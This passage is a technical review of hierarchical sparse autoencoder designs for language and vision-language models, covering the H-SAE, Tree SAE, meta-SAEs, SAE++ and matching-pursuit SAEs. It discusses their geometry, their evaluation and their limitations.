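At layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, a child feature in Luo and colleagues' HSAE fires without its parent 23% of the time, because the loss encourages the two to fire together but does not require it. A stricter design can switch the child off whenever its parent is off. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) used this design for the two-level H-SAE in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. *Tree SAE* used it about a year later with trees of up to four levels. The H-SAE builds directly on a theory of how language models arrange broad and specific concepts.

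### A specific concept as a broad one plus a refinement

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) studies the last step of a language model, which turns the final activation into probabilities for the next token. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector called its unembedding. A token's score is the dot product of its unembedding with the final activation, and the odds between two tokens depend on the difference between their scores.

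For a concept such as "animal", Park and colleagues look for a vector that makes animal words more likely when added to the activation, without changing the odds between animal words such as "dog" and "owl". The vector must therefore raise every animal word's logit by the same amount. They prove that, after a suitable shift and rescaling of the space, any such vector has the same positive dot product with the unembedding of every animal word and a dot product of zero with that of every other word. The rescaling, called whitening, makes the unembeddings vary equally in all directions.

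In an invented example with two dimensions, "dog" has the unembedding (1, 1), "owl" has (1, −1) and "lamp" has (0, 0). Adding each concept vector to the activation changes the scores as follows:

| Concept vector | "dog" | "owl" | "lamp" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal: (1, 0) | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Mammal: (1, 1) | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bird: (1, −1) | 0 | +2 | 0 |

The mammal vector is the animal vector plus a refinement, (0, 1), which is perpendicular to it. The theory predicts this for any broad concept and a more specific one within it:

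$$\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{mammal}} - \boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{animal}}) = 0 .$$

A set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, forms a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one alternative at each corner. With only mammal and bird, the polytope is the line segment from (1, 1) to (1, −1), and the first coordinate, the animal component, is 1 at every point on it.

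This matters for SAEs because the vectors for a broad concept and a specific one overlap. In the example, the animal and mammal vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Park and colleagues suggest that such directions may be hard for an SAE to separate, and that a dictionary of broad concepts and refinements would be cleaner and just as easy to interpret. In the notation of the earlier examples, "mammal" is $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$, and they recommend a dictionary that contains $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$.

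### How well the geometry has held up

Park and colleagues estimated vectors for more than 900 WordNet concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 3. In Gemma, adding a vector pointing from "plant" to "animal" to the activation raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average. Within the animal category, the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words changed by only −0.06 on average, but the change varied between word pairs, with a standard deviation of 1.2.

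The right angles are harder to interpret. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, argues that they would appear for almost any concepts. The example above illustrates the problem, because "dog" and "owl" are perpendicular and the animal vector is simply their average. If $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are any two perpendicular token vectors of length 1, their average satisfies the same equation:

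$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}) \cdot \big(\mathbf{a} - \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b})\big) = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2} = 0 .$$

A made-up category containing "dog" and "sandwich" would also pass the test. Whitening pushes token vectors towards right angles to each other, and unrelated vectors in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions are already nearly perpendicular. The post shows similar plots for nonsense categories, for joy and sadness, and for unembeddings with random values.

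Kiho Park replied that the joy and sadness plot was made without estimating a vector for joy. With that vector included, the cosine similarity that should have been near zero was 0.68. But Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, and a revision of the paper added several. The right angles disappeared when the parent was chosen at random. They remained when the unembeddings were shuffled among the words, which confirms that overlapping word lists can produce right angles without any shared meaning. Park and colleagues then estimated each concept's vector from its own random 70% of words, so that a parent's list no longer had to contain its child's. After this change, the right angles remained only for the real concepts, not the shuffled ones.

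This answers the objection for right angles, but the polytopes are still weak evidence because almost any small set of vectors in a high-dimensional space forms the corners of a polytope.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, give a simpler reason for the geometry. Words close together in WordNet also tend to appear near each other in text. For example, "tree" occurs near "plant" more often than near "organism". Assuming that co-occurrence falls exponentially with distance in WordNet, they prove that word vectors built from such counts vary most between broad branches, such as plants and animals, and less between finer ones, such as birds and fish. Gemma 2B's unembeddings follow this order. Vectors computed from the fitted formula alone also come close to Park and colleagues' right angles, but don't match them exactly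 even without noise.

So the geometry exists, but only approximately, and it can arise without a special mechanism for hierarchies. An SAE can use it whatever its cause. The larger gap is that Park and colleagues' method works only at the final layer, while researchers mostly apply SAEs to earlier layers.

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) examined those layers in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, using hierarchies such as Tokyo, Japan and Eastern Asia. For each kind of hierarchy, they estimated a linear map from a child's activation to its parent's activation at a later layer, then inverted it to get a direction for each parent. In Llama 3.1 8B, these directions identified the right parent for 75% of test examples. Replacing one parent's direction with another's made the model prefer the new parent in 56% of cases, compared with 0.14% for random directions.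 In Qwen3 14B, the directions identified the parents of organisms 80% of the time, but the replacement worked only 12% of the time. Neither score measures whether directions are at right angles. The results show that internal layers contain information about parents in linear form, even where the model's answers hardly depend on the directions found. Most of the useful information was in fairly low-dimensional subspaces.

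Representing each concept with a single vector may also be too simple. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites work showing that some concepts need several dimensions, and an argument that a concept consists of relations that stay stable in a given context.

### The H-SAE: a small dictionary behind each broad feature

The H-SAE copies this geometry. It has a top dictionary of broad features, and behind each broad feature is a small dictionary of 16 or 64 sub-features. Its reconstruction of an activation $\mathbf{x}$ is

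$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{j \in T(\mathbf{x})} \Big( z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{U}_j\, g_j(\mathbf{V}_j \mathbf{x}) \Big) .$$

- $T(\mathbf{x})$ is the set of the 32 broad features with the highest scores on this input. Feature $j$ fires with strength $z_j$ and has the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_j$.
- $\mathbf{V}_j$ is a matrix that reduces the activation to a few numbers, four if there are 16 sub-features and eight if there are 64.
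- $g_j$ is a small SAE that works on those numbers and keeps only its highest-scoring sub-feature.
- $\mathbf{U}_j$ is a matrix that turns the result back into a full-sized vector.

The sum includes a small dictionary only if its broad feature is in $T(\mathbf{x})$, so a "corgi" sub-feature can't contribute unless "dog" is active. The limit of one sub-feature reflects the polytope, because a dog is a corgi or a greyhound but not both. If no alternative fits, the chosen sub-feature can have a strength close to zero. In one H-SAE trained on Gemma's unembeddings, the token "Queen" activates a feature for "king" at 0.53, but the selected sub-feature, for crowns, has a strength of about −0.001. (The activation function lets small negative values through.)

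The small dictionaries add little computation because at most 32 of them run on any input. For an activation with $n$ coordinates, the encoder of a top dictionary with 16,384 features needs $16{,}384\,n$ multiplications. Moving into and out of the 32 four-dimensional subspaces takes $2 \times 32 \times 4 \times n = 256\,n$, which is less than 2% of that, and the work inside the subspaces is smaller still. With 16 sub-features for each top feature, the dictionary grows from 16,384 features to about 278,000. Storage grows more than computation because each broad feature needs its own two matrices, so the H-SAE has about five times as many parameters as its top dictionary alone.

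Muchane and colleagues train all the parts together with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + 0.1\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{top}} \rVert_2^2 + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ortho}} + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} ,$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{top}}$ is the reconstruction from the broad features alone. Without this second term, a broad feature could act as a mere switch for its sub-features. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ortho}}$ pushes the encoder direction of each broad feature to be perpendicular to the decoder directions of the others. The researchers hoped this would discourage redundant features, but they keep it mainly because it prevents dead ones. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$ is a small L1 penalty. When they left out either of the last two terms in small trial versions, the features looked about as meaningful as before.

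The second term also encourages hedging, as the inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE do. In the earlier 60/40 data, a single broad feature halves its own error by tilting from $\mathbf{p}$ towards $\mathbf{c}$. Two sub-features, one for $\mathbf{p}$ and one for $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$, can correct the remaining error whether or not the broad feature tilts. Apart from a tiny difference in the L1 penalty, the loss is therefore lower when the "dog" feature contains some "labrador".

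### What the H-SAE learned from Gemma

The main test used a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, collected from Wikipedia articles in many languages. The baselines were TopK SAEs that also keep 32 features.

At the sizes tested, the H-SAEs reconstructed the activations better than ordinary SAEs did, and Gemma's predictions worsened less when the reconstructions replaced the originals. An H-SAE with 64 sub-features per broad feature did about as well as an ordinary SAE that took four times as much computation. But an H-SAE with 32 active broad features can also have 32 active sub-features, so it can use up to 64 terms where the ordinary SAE uses 32. Some of its advantage may come from this lower sparsity rather than from the hierarchy.

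On the first-letter task, the H-SAEs had less absorption than the TopK SAEs, and their absorption grew more slowly with dictionary size. The gate explains part of this difference, because a sub-feature fires only when its parent does and so can't absorb the parent's cases. But one broad feature can still absorb cases from another, as in an ordinary SAE.

Muchane and colleagues also tested for duplicate features across languages, since ordinary SAEs can learn one feature for an English full stop and another for a French one. They took 1,000 English passages of 16 to 48 tokens and had a language model translate them into French, Spanish and German. For each pair of languages, they compared the eight strongest features on the last token and counted those that appeared in only one of the two lists. The count ranges from 0 for identical lists to 16 for lists with no features in common.

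| Languages | H-SAE | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| English and French | 8.4 | 9.8 |
| English and Spanish | 8.2 | 9.6 |
| English and German | 9.4 | 10.9 |
| French and Spanish | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| French and German | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Spanish and German | 7.5 | 9.3 |

The H-SAE did better for every language pair, but only modestly. For English and French, the two lists share 3.8 of their eight features on average, up from 3.1. Neither design can be expected to share all eight, because a translation may end with a different word. The lists probably contain only broad features, in which case the test also doesn't show whether the sub-features agree across languages.

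The learned families are mostly sensible. A feature for marriage has sub-features for divorce, engagement and marriage itself, and one for question words has sub-features for "what", "where" and "who". A "Bay Area" feature has a sub-feature for Stanford. Only some of the sub-features are kinds of the broader concept. Stanford is a place in the Bay Area, and divorce ends a marriage, so the links reflect shared topics as well as categories.

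The airport feature doesn't fit the rule of one sub-feature at a time. Its sub-features include US airports, the word "airport" and the size of an airport. A sentence about the size of an American airport matches all three, but the H-SAE can activate only one. The polytope describes alternatives that exclude each other, so it doesn't suit the many refinements of a concept that can occur together.

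Muchane and colleagues acknowledge that some broad features remain hard to interpret and that reconstruction is far from perfect. Their choice of distance may be one reason. When they trained H-SAEs on Gemma's unembeddings, the features made no sense without whitening, but for the layer 20 H-SAEs they measured error with ordinary Euclidean distance.

### Why co-activation is not enough to link two features

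In the H-SAE, the gate lets a child fire only when its parent does, so the pair always passes a co-activation test. Researchers who link features after training often rely on the same test, using co-activation or masked cosine similarity. *Tree SAE* argues that passing it is little evidence that two features are related in meaning, and gives two examples from its own dictionaries for GPT-2 Small.

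One feature fires on a fifth of all tokens but has no clear meaning. Its decoder direction is close to the direction in which the activations vary most. Most of the dictionary's interpretable, less frequent features never fire without it, so judging by co-activation, it is their parent. Frequency alone can't explain this, since a feature that fired on a random fifth of tokens would accompany an unrelated feature only 20% of the time. Gating may explain some of these pairs, because any feature that the SAE had placed under the frequent one could not fire without it.

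The parent in the other example fires much less often and responds mainly to expressions of time, such as "today", "morning" and "weekdays". Co-activation identifies three children. Two respond to more specific expressions of time, including Monday, but the third fires on "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature is weakly active on those political words, and the co-activation test counts any activation above zero as a full match. Ungated dictionaries have the same problem. In a Matryoshka SAE, an unrelated pair of features had a co-activation of 0.98.

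The paper therefore adds a second requirement, the reconstruction condition: the decoder directions of parent and child must both point towards the concept that the child detects. To estimate the direction of this concept, the researchers train a linear probe to distinguish the tokens on which the child fires from all other tokens. If $\mathbf{d}^*$ is the probe's direction and all vectors have length 1, the reconstruction score is

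$$S(p, c) = \min\big(\mathbf{d}^* \cdot \mathbf{d}_c ,\; \mathbf{d}^* \cdot \mathbf{d}_p\big) .$$

Suppose the child detects labradors and $\mathbf{d}^*$ is $(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c})/\sqrt{2}$, where $\mathbf{p}$ stands for "dog" as before. Let $\mathbf{q}$ be an unrelated direction.

| Parent direction | Child direction | Parent's match | Child's match | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{p}$ | $\mathbf{c}$ | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
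| $\mathbf{p}$ | $(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c})/\sqrt{2}$ | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |
| $\mathbf{q}$ | $(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c})/\sqrt{2}$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The score rules out the unrelated parent, which co-activation alone doesn't. But the score doesn't distinguish the intended pair in the first row from the absorbed pair in the second. Co-activation does, because an absorbed parent doesn't fire when its child fires.

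In the real dictionaries, the very frequent feature matched none of the probes for its ten closest supposed children, and the political feature scored much lower than the other two children of the time feature. The reconstruction score alone can also be misleading, since a feature for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matches the Monday probe slightly better than the time feature does. The probe is also trained on the child's own activity, so if the child has no clear meaning, neither does $\mathbf{d}^*$.

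### How a Tree SAE trains its links

A Tree SAE arranges a single dictionary in two or four levels. Each feature either has a parent at some lower-numbered level or belongs directly to an imaginary root that is always on. If $a(i)$ is the parent of feature $i$, the gated activation is

$$f_i^*(\mathbf{x}) = \begin{cases} f_i(\mathbf{x}) & \text{if } f_{a(i)}^*(\mathbf{x}) > 0 , \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

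The rule applies at every level, so a feature can fire only if all its ancestors are active. The loss has the same form as in a Matryoshka SAE, with the levels as the nested dictionaries, so a parent has to be useful without its children.

The paper offers a proof that gating and this loss together align a parent with its child's concept. It considers one parent and one child with nearly perpendicular decoder directions, which have to reconstruct a single concept direction $\mathbf{d}^*$. Let $S_p$ and $S_c$ be their cosine similarities with it. Once the feature activations have their best values, the two losses are approximately

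$$\text{ordinary: } 1 - S_p^2 - S_c^2 , \qquad \text{layered: } 2 - 2S_p^2 - S_c^2 .$$

For perpendicular directions, $S_p^2 + S_c^2$ can't exceed 1. The ordinary loss is zero whenever the sum equals 1, even if the parent is unrelated ($S_p=0$). The layered loss is zero only when $S_p=1$ and $S_c=0$. The parent then represents the child's concept by itself and the child adds nothing, so the reconstruction score is 0. The paper mentions this outcome as one of two possibilities, although in the simplified setting it has the lowest layered loss. A parent with several different children can't point along all of their concepts at once, which probably makes this outcome less common in practice.

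Features die easily under gating because the children of a parent that seldom fires are seldom trained. The training program periodically moves dead children to new parents. Each parent has a capacity $C_p$, the total loss on the inputs where it fires. The program assigns children one at a time to the parent with the highest $C_p/(k_p+1)$, where $k_p$ is the number of children that parent already has. With capacities of 9, 5 and 2 and four children to place, the parents get three, one and none. This maximizes the smallest share of capacity per child. Halfway through training, the program attaches any features still dead to the root, so that they can fire on any input.

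The procedure moves a dead child to a parent whose inputs have a lot of remaining error, regardless of meaning, and whatever the child then learns becomes that parent's refinement. A feature that fires on a fifth of all tokens is likely to have a very high capacity, so the procedure may send many children to the kind of parent the paper warns about.

### Tests on GPT-2 Small

The main experiments compared Tree SAEs with TopK and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, using dictionaries of 24,576 features and L0 values from 32 to 80. They also included matching-pursuit SAEs, which select features one at a time.

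| Measure | Result for Tree SAEs |
|---|---|
| Splitting and absorption on first letters | About equal to Matryoshka, better than TopK; matching pursuit worst |
| Features that merge concepts | Slightly more than Matryoshka, far fewer than TopK |
| Reconstruction | Better than Matryoshka and TopK; matching pursuit best |
| Automated interpretability | About equal to Matryoshka |

Matryoshka SAEs usually reconstruct slightly less well in order to keep broad features intact. The Tree SAEs avoided this loss, which is unexpected because gating only restricts which features may fire. With dictionaries of about 6,000 features, Tree SAEs also did better than Matryoshka SAEs on splitting, absorption and merged concepts, but with 49,000 features the two designs performed about equally.

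The researchers also counted how many parent-child pairs meet the reconstruction condition. For each SAE, they sampled 100 parents from the more frequent half of the features and found children for each. A pair passed if both decoder directions were among the five in the whole dictionary that best matched the child's probe. Tree SAEs had many more passing pairs than the other designs, both for the links in their own trees and for pairs chosen by co-activation. Matryoshka SAEs train with the same layered loss, so the gap between the two designs is evidence that gating helps. However, the researchers designed their SAE to pass this test, and some of the tree's own links still fail it.

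They also report that children of the same parent fire together less than 3% of the time, and conclude that the children cover different cases. But the sparsity limits would keep this figure low even if they didn't. In the two-level version with an L0 of 32, only six of the 18,432 second-level features can fire on any one input.

Dead features are the main practical problem. In a trial with four levels, reallocation cut the share of dead features in the third level from 8% to almost zero. The paper still lists a high number of dead features among its limitations, probably because its main experiments used different settings. The trial used Gao and colleagues' extra loss for dead features at every level, whereas the main experiments used it only at the first, to improve reconstruction even though more features would die.

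### What gating guarantees

The two designs apply the same rule to differently shaped hierarchies.

| | H-SAE | Tree SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 2 | 2 or 4 |
| Children per parent | 16 or 64 for every parent | Varies |
| Children active at once under one parent | 1 | Any number, within each level's limit |
| Child directions | Within a subspace of 4 or 8 dimensions | Unrestricted |
| Links | The same throughout training | Dead children can move |

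In both, every linked child fires only with its parent by construction, so the share of child firings that include the parent would be 100% even if the links were random. This share is therefore no longer evidence that a hierarchy is real. Grandien and colleagues found this uninformative consistency in H-SAEs for images.

Gating doesn't guarantee that the parent fires wherever it should. If a punctuation feature fails to fire on commas, the gate also turns off its comma child on those tokens. The pair still looks consistent, but no feature in the branch fires on commas. Gating makes such a gap increase the reconstruction loss more, because both features are missing, and the loss on the broad features alone discourages it further. But a feature outside the branch can take over the missing cases, so finding the gap still requires labelled examples.

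A Tree SAE also lets a child fire whenever its parent's activation is above zero, so a parent that responds weakly to an unrelated child's inputs can let that child through. The time feature's weak response to political words is consistent with this. A higher threshold would remove some of these pairs, but it might also silence children whose parents are only weakly relevant. In an H-SAE, the parent has to be among the 32 strongest broad features, so a very weak response is less likely to be enough.

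A strict gate suits concepts that always imply their parents, as "Labrador" implies "dog". Threats usually come with an angry tone, but not always, so a threat feature placed under "anger" would miss the calm ones. *Tree SAE* proposes a softer gate to reduce the number of dead features. Such a gate could also let the threat feature fire without its parent, but it would then no longer guarantee the hierarchy, and researchers would again have to measure how often the hierarchy holds.

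## Second dictionaries trained on a first, and encoders that work in steps

The H-SAE and the Tree SAE build their levels into one dictionary that learns from activations. A second level can also come from training another SAE on what the first has learned. Stacking trains the second SAE on the first one's feature activations, while meta-SAEs and SAE++ train it on the first one's decoder directions. Matching-pursuit SAEs have only one dictionary, but their encoder picks features one at a time, choosing each to explain what the earlier ones did not.

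Stacking and training on directions tend to group features for different reasons. If most photographs of trucks also show a road, the "truck" and "road" features often fire together, and a stacked SAE can save space by representing both with one feature. An SAE trained on decoder directions has no information about which features fire together, so it is more likely to group "truck" with "jeep" if their directions are similar.

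### Squeezing six active features through two

Zhao and colleagues, who developed SAE++, prove a theorem about the limits of stacking. In their experiments, the first SAE has 20,000 features, with 6 active per input. The second has 10,000 features, with 2 active per input, and must reconstruct the strengths of the first SAE's 6 active features from those 2.

The proof is a counting argument. There are about $9 \times 10^{22}$ ways to choose 6 features out of 20,000, but only about $5 \times 10^{7}$ ways to choose 2 out of 10,000. On average, each pair would have to represent almost $2 \times 10^{15}$ different sets of six, and only the strengths of the two features could distinguish those sets.

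Strengths can take any value, so in principle two of them could carry all this information. The theorem therefore assumes that the decoder isn't infinitely sensitive. Let $B$ be the maximum length of a first-level code, $R$ the maximum length of a second-level code, and $L$ the most that the rebuilt code can change per unit of change in the second-level code. No second SAE can rebuild every possible code to within $B/8$ if

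$$\binom{10{,}000}{2}\left(1+\frac{8RL}{B}\right)^{2} < \binom{20{,}000}{6} .$$

With these numbers, the inequality holds unless $RL/B$ is above about 5 million, so the assumption is mild.

The theorem's weak point is that it covers "every possible code", while real images produce only a tiny share of the possible sets of six features. "Truck" and "road", for example, occur together far more often than "truck" and "coral". A stacked SAE could rebuild the common sets well and fail only on sets that never occur. The theorem also doesn't show that the second-level features would be meaningless. A level for broad concepts is supposed to lose detail, and "vehicle" and "street" may be a good summary of a photograph even if nobody can recover the six original features from them. Zhao and colleagues limit the result to uniform reconstruction.

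The theorem does not apply to SAE++ because its second level reconstructs one decoder direction at a time, which is easier than reconstructing codes or activations.

The experiments are stronger evidence against stacking than the theorem is, though they cover only one implementation. On ImageNet photographs, 10% of the stacked SAE's first-level features ended up in a group of two or more, compared with 57% for SAE++. The stacked SAE's groups were also much less coherent, by a measure described below.

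### The parts of an "Einstein" feature

Leask and colleagues introduced meta-SAEs to test whether the features of a large dictionary break down into smaller parts. They trained a meta-SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 features. Each direction is one example, so the dataset is small, and training went through it 2,000 times. The meta-SAE has 2,304 features and uses about four of them to reconstruct each direction. These reconstructions explain 55% of the variance in the directions.

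The feature for Albert Einstein breaks down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. A rugby feature has parts for sports, sports leagues, Ireland, and words that start with R. A feature for the Android operating system has parts for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

These are mostly components rather than broader categories. "Scientist" could be a parent of "Einstein" in a hierarchy because Einstein was a scientist, but "electricity" and "capital E" could not. A broader category has to apply to every case of the narrower one, whereas a component only has to help reconstruct the feature's direction. A feature also has several components, so the links don't form a tree.

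To check whether the parts make sense, Leask and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe each part from the features that contain it. They then gave the model the descriptions of one feature's parts and asked it to pick that feature out of five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% by guessing. The test is fairly lenient, because the four wrong options were random features and the correct one could be among those the model had used to write the descriptions.

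The parts that a meta-SAE finds closely resemble the features of an ordinary small SAE. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-SAE's decoder directions with the nearest ones from a small SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. A meta-SAE therefore largely reproduces a small dictionary, but it also shows which of that dictionary's features make up each feature of the larger SAE.

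These links make it possible to translate activations from the large dictionary into the smaller one. If feature $i$ has the direction $\mathbf{d}_i \approx \sum_k a_{ik}\mathbf{u}_k$, where $\mathbf{u}_k$ is the direction of part $k$ and $a_{ik}$ its weight, then

$$\sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i \approx \sum_k \Big(\sum_i f_i\,a_{ik}\Big)\mathbf{u}_k .$$

Suppose "Einstein" fires with strength 2 and contains "scientist" with weight 0.5, while "laboratory" fires with strength 1 and contains "scientist" with weight 0.3. The implied strength of "scientist" is then $2 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.3 = 1.3$, even if no "scientist" feature fired. In principle, this could recover a broad feature's activations where absorption has removed them, but the estimate would be rough because the parts leave 45% of the variance in the directions unexplained.

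### Training both levels together in SAE++

A meta-SAE takes the first dictionary as it is. SAE++ trains the two levels at the same time, so that the second can change the first. The first level's loss, $\mathcal{L}_1$, is the usual reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. The second level's loss has the same form, with the $n_1$ first-level decoder directions as its inputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{j=1}^{n_1}\Big(\lVert \mathbf{d}_j - \hat{\mathbf{d}}_j \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_2 S(\mathbf{g}(\mathbf{d}_j))\Big) .$$

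Here $\mathbf{g}(\mathbf{d}_j)$ holds the second-level activations for direction $\mathbf{d}_j$, and $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_j$ is the rebuilt direction. Training minimises the average of $\mathcal{L}_1$ plus $\alpha\mathcal{L}_2$, where $\alpha$ is a constant. Training can lower $\mathcal{L}_2$ by improving the second SAE or by moving the first-level directions to where two second-level features can rebuild them. Each step includes only directions whose features fired on the current batch.

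After training, each first-level feature gets one parent, the second-level feature that responds most strongly to its direction. In the published examples, "truck" and "jeep" share a parent that the researchers call "vehicle", and "pinwheels" and "waterwheels" share one for rotating structures.

Zhao and colleagues tested SAE++ on three models that process images and text: Qwen3-VL 4B, Gemma 3 4B and LLaVA 1.5 13B. The images came from ImageNet, COCO (everyday scenes), iNaturalist (species) and a small set about colour. To measure coherence, they took image embeddings from a separate vision model and averaged them for each feature, giving more weight to images on which the feature fired strongly. A parent's coherence is the average cosine similarity between its children's averages. SAE++ had the highest mean coherence in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. These are the results for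 ImageNet and COCO:

| Model and images | SAE++ | Matryoshka | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-VL, COCO | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3, ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3, COCO | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| LLaVA, ImageNet | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| LLaVA, COCO | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.28 |

Some of these scores are suspiciously high. For Qwen3-VL on ImageNet, the median parent scored 0.9999, which means its children respond to practically the same images. Two copies of a truck feature would score that high, but separate features for trucks and jeeps probably wouldn't, because they should respond to different photographs. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the measure doesn't penalise duplicates.

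The average also gives every parent equal weight, however many children it has. In the same experiment, 162 parents had at least two children. Half of these had four or fewer, while the largest had 763. Most of the grouped features therefore belong to a minority of large groups, but the score mainly reflects the small ones.

The comparison between designs is also uneven because SAEs without a built-in hierarchy got their parents from co-activation rather than from directions. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran a control that used the same clustering procedure to group every design's decoder directions. SAE++ still came first in all four settings tested, with scores from 0.70 to 0.93, so its advantage comes at least partly from its first-level features.

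Ablations point the same way. The table shows mean coherence for Qwen3-VL on ImageNet.

| Version | Coherence |
|---|---|
| Full SAE++ | 0.78 |
| Second level influences the first only through its encoder | 0.71 |
| Second level has no influence on the first | 0.63 |
| Agglomerative clustering instead of a second SAE | 0.70 |
| Spectral clustering instead of a second SAE | 0.65 |

When the second SAE cannot influence the first level, it groups features less coherently than agglomerative clustering does. Most of the benefit seems to come from reshaping the first dictionary so that its directions are easy to group. This could bring related features closer together or produce near-copies, and either would raise the coherence score. The reshaping does little harm to reconstruction. With six active features, SAE++ left 0.46% of the variance unexplained, and a Matryoshka SAE of the same size left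 0.48%.

### Steering a whole group of features

If a group represents one concept, changing all its features together should add that concept to a model's output or remove it. Zhao and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-VL with ten second-level features and 1,000 concept-image pairs. To insert a concept, they set every feature in the group to three times its typical strength on images of the concept. To suppress it, they set the features to the negative of that value, which does more than switch them off. The model then wrote a one-sentence caption, and four language models judged whether the caption expressed the concept.

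| Intervention | Insertion succeeded | Suppression succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 0% |
| Random feature | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Matched Matryoshka features | 40.9% | 23.6% |
| Best single SAE++ feature | 59.9% | 34.1% |
| Whole SAE++ group | 71.0% | 40.1% |

The groups clearly affect what the model describes, and the changes seem fairly specific. Judgments about 20 unrelated concepts changed in fewer than 1% of cases, although those concepts were already rare in the captions.

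It is less clear that the group has an effect its best feature lacks. If several features have similar directions, setting them all to a high value pushes the activation further along roughly the same line. A fair control would push the activation equally far using the best feature alone. The comparison with Matryoshka SAEs also gives SAE++ an advantage, because the researchers chose the concepts from SAE++ groups and then looked for Matryoshka features that fired on the same images.

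### Does a similar direction mean a shared concept?

The punctuation example shows when this method can find a broad concept. Suppose a dictionary has split punctuation into features along $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}_1$, $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}_2$ and so on. Any two of these directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because they share $\mathbf{p}$. The average of two has a similarity of 0.82 with $\mathbf{p}$, and the average of ten has 0.95. A second SAE that groups them therefore recovers a direction close to the lost punctuation feature.

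If the dictionary instead contains the clean directions $\mathbf{p}$, $\mathbf{c}_1$ and $\mathbf{c}_2$, they are all perpendicular, so a second dictionary has no shared component by which to group them. The comma and full-stop features are still children of punctuation, but this relationship can't be recovered from their directions. Training a second dictionary on decoder directions therefore works best when the first dictionary's specific features have absorbed the broad one.

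Directions can also be similar for reasons unrelated to a category. "Cold" and "mild" may cover neighbouring parts of one scale, two features may be copies, or two words may share a first letter, as in the Einstein example. Similar directions therefore suggest a shared concept but don't prove there is one. ImageNet's labels form a hierarchy, which would allow a more direct test. If a parent of "truck" and "jeep" represents vehicles, its direction should also respond to buses and trams that have no feature in the group.

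### Matching pursuit in two steps

An ordinary encoder scores every feature against the same activation. In *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), Costa, Fel and colleagues replace it with matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing. The resulting MP-SAE has no separate encoder directions. It starts with the whole activation as its remainder, $\mathbf{r}_0 = \mathbf{x}$, and repeats one step:

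$$i_t = \arg\max_i\, \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{r}_t , \qquad \mathbf{r}_{t+1} = \mathbf{r}_t - (\mathbf{d}_{i_t} \cdot \mathbf{r}_t)\,\mathbf{d}_{i_t} .$$

In words, it picks the feature that best matches the remainder, then subtracts that feature's contribution. The decoder directions have length 1.

Take an invented photograph of a dog in snow, with the activation $\mathbf{x} = (4, 1)$, and a dictionary of three features:

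| Feature | Direction | Score in step 1 | Score in step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| Wolf | (0.8, 0.6) | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Snow | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

In step 1, "dog" has the highest score. Subtracting 4 times its direction leaves the remainder (0, 1). In step 2, the score of "wolf" falls from 3.8 to 0.6, because most of it came from what wolves have in common with dogs. "Snow" now has the highest score, and subtracting it leaves nothing.

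A TopK encoder with the same directions and $K=2$ would pick "dog" and "wolf". It would count their shared part twice and reconstruct the activation as (7.04, 2.28). A trained TopK SAE learns encoder directions that reduce this double counting, but it still can't choose one feature based on which others it has chosen. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) uses a matching-pursuit encoder for this reason, and gives added complexity as the encoder's main disadvantage.

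Each step lowers the squared error by the square of the chosen score, from 17 to 1 to 0 in the example. Further steps never raise the error, so a user can change the number of active features after training. Costa and colleagues confirmed this on vision models and on a small TinyStories model. By contrast, TopK SAEs could get much worse when they used more features than in training.

### What the steps have to do with hierarchy

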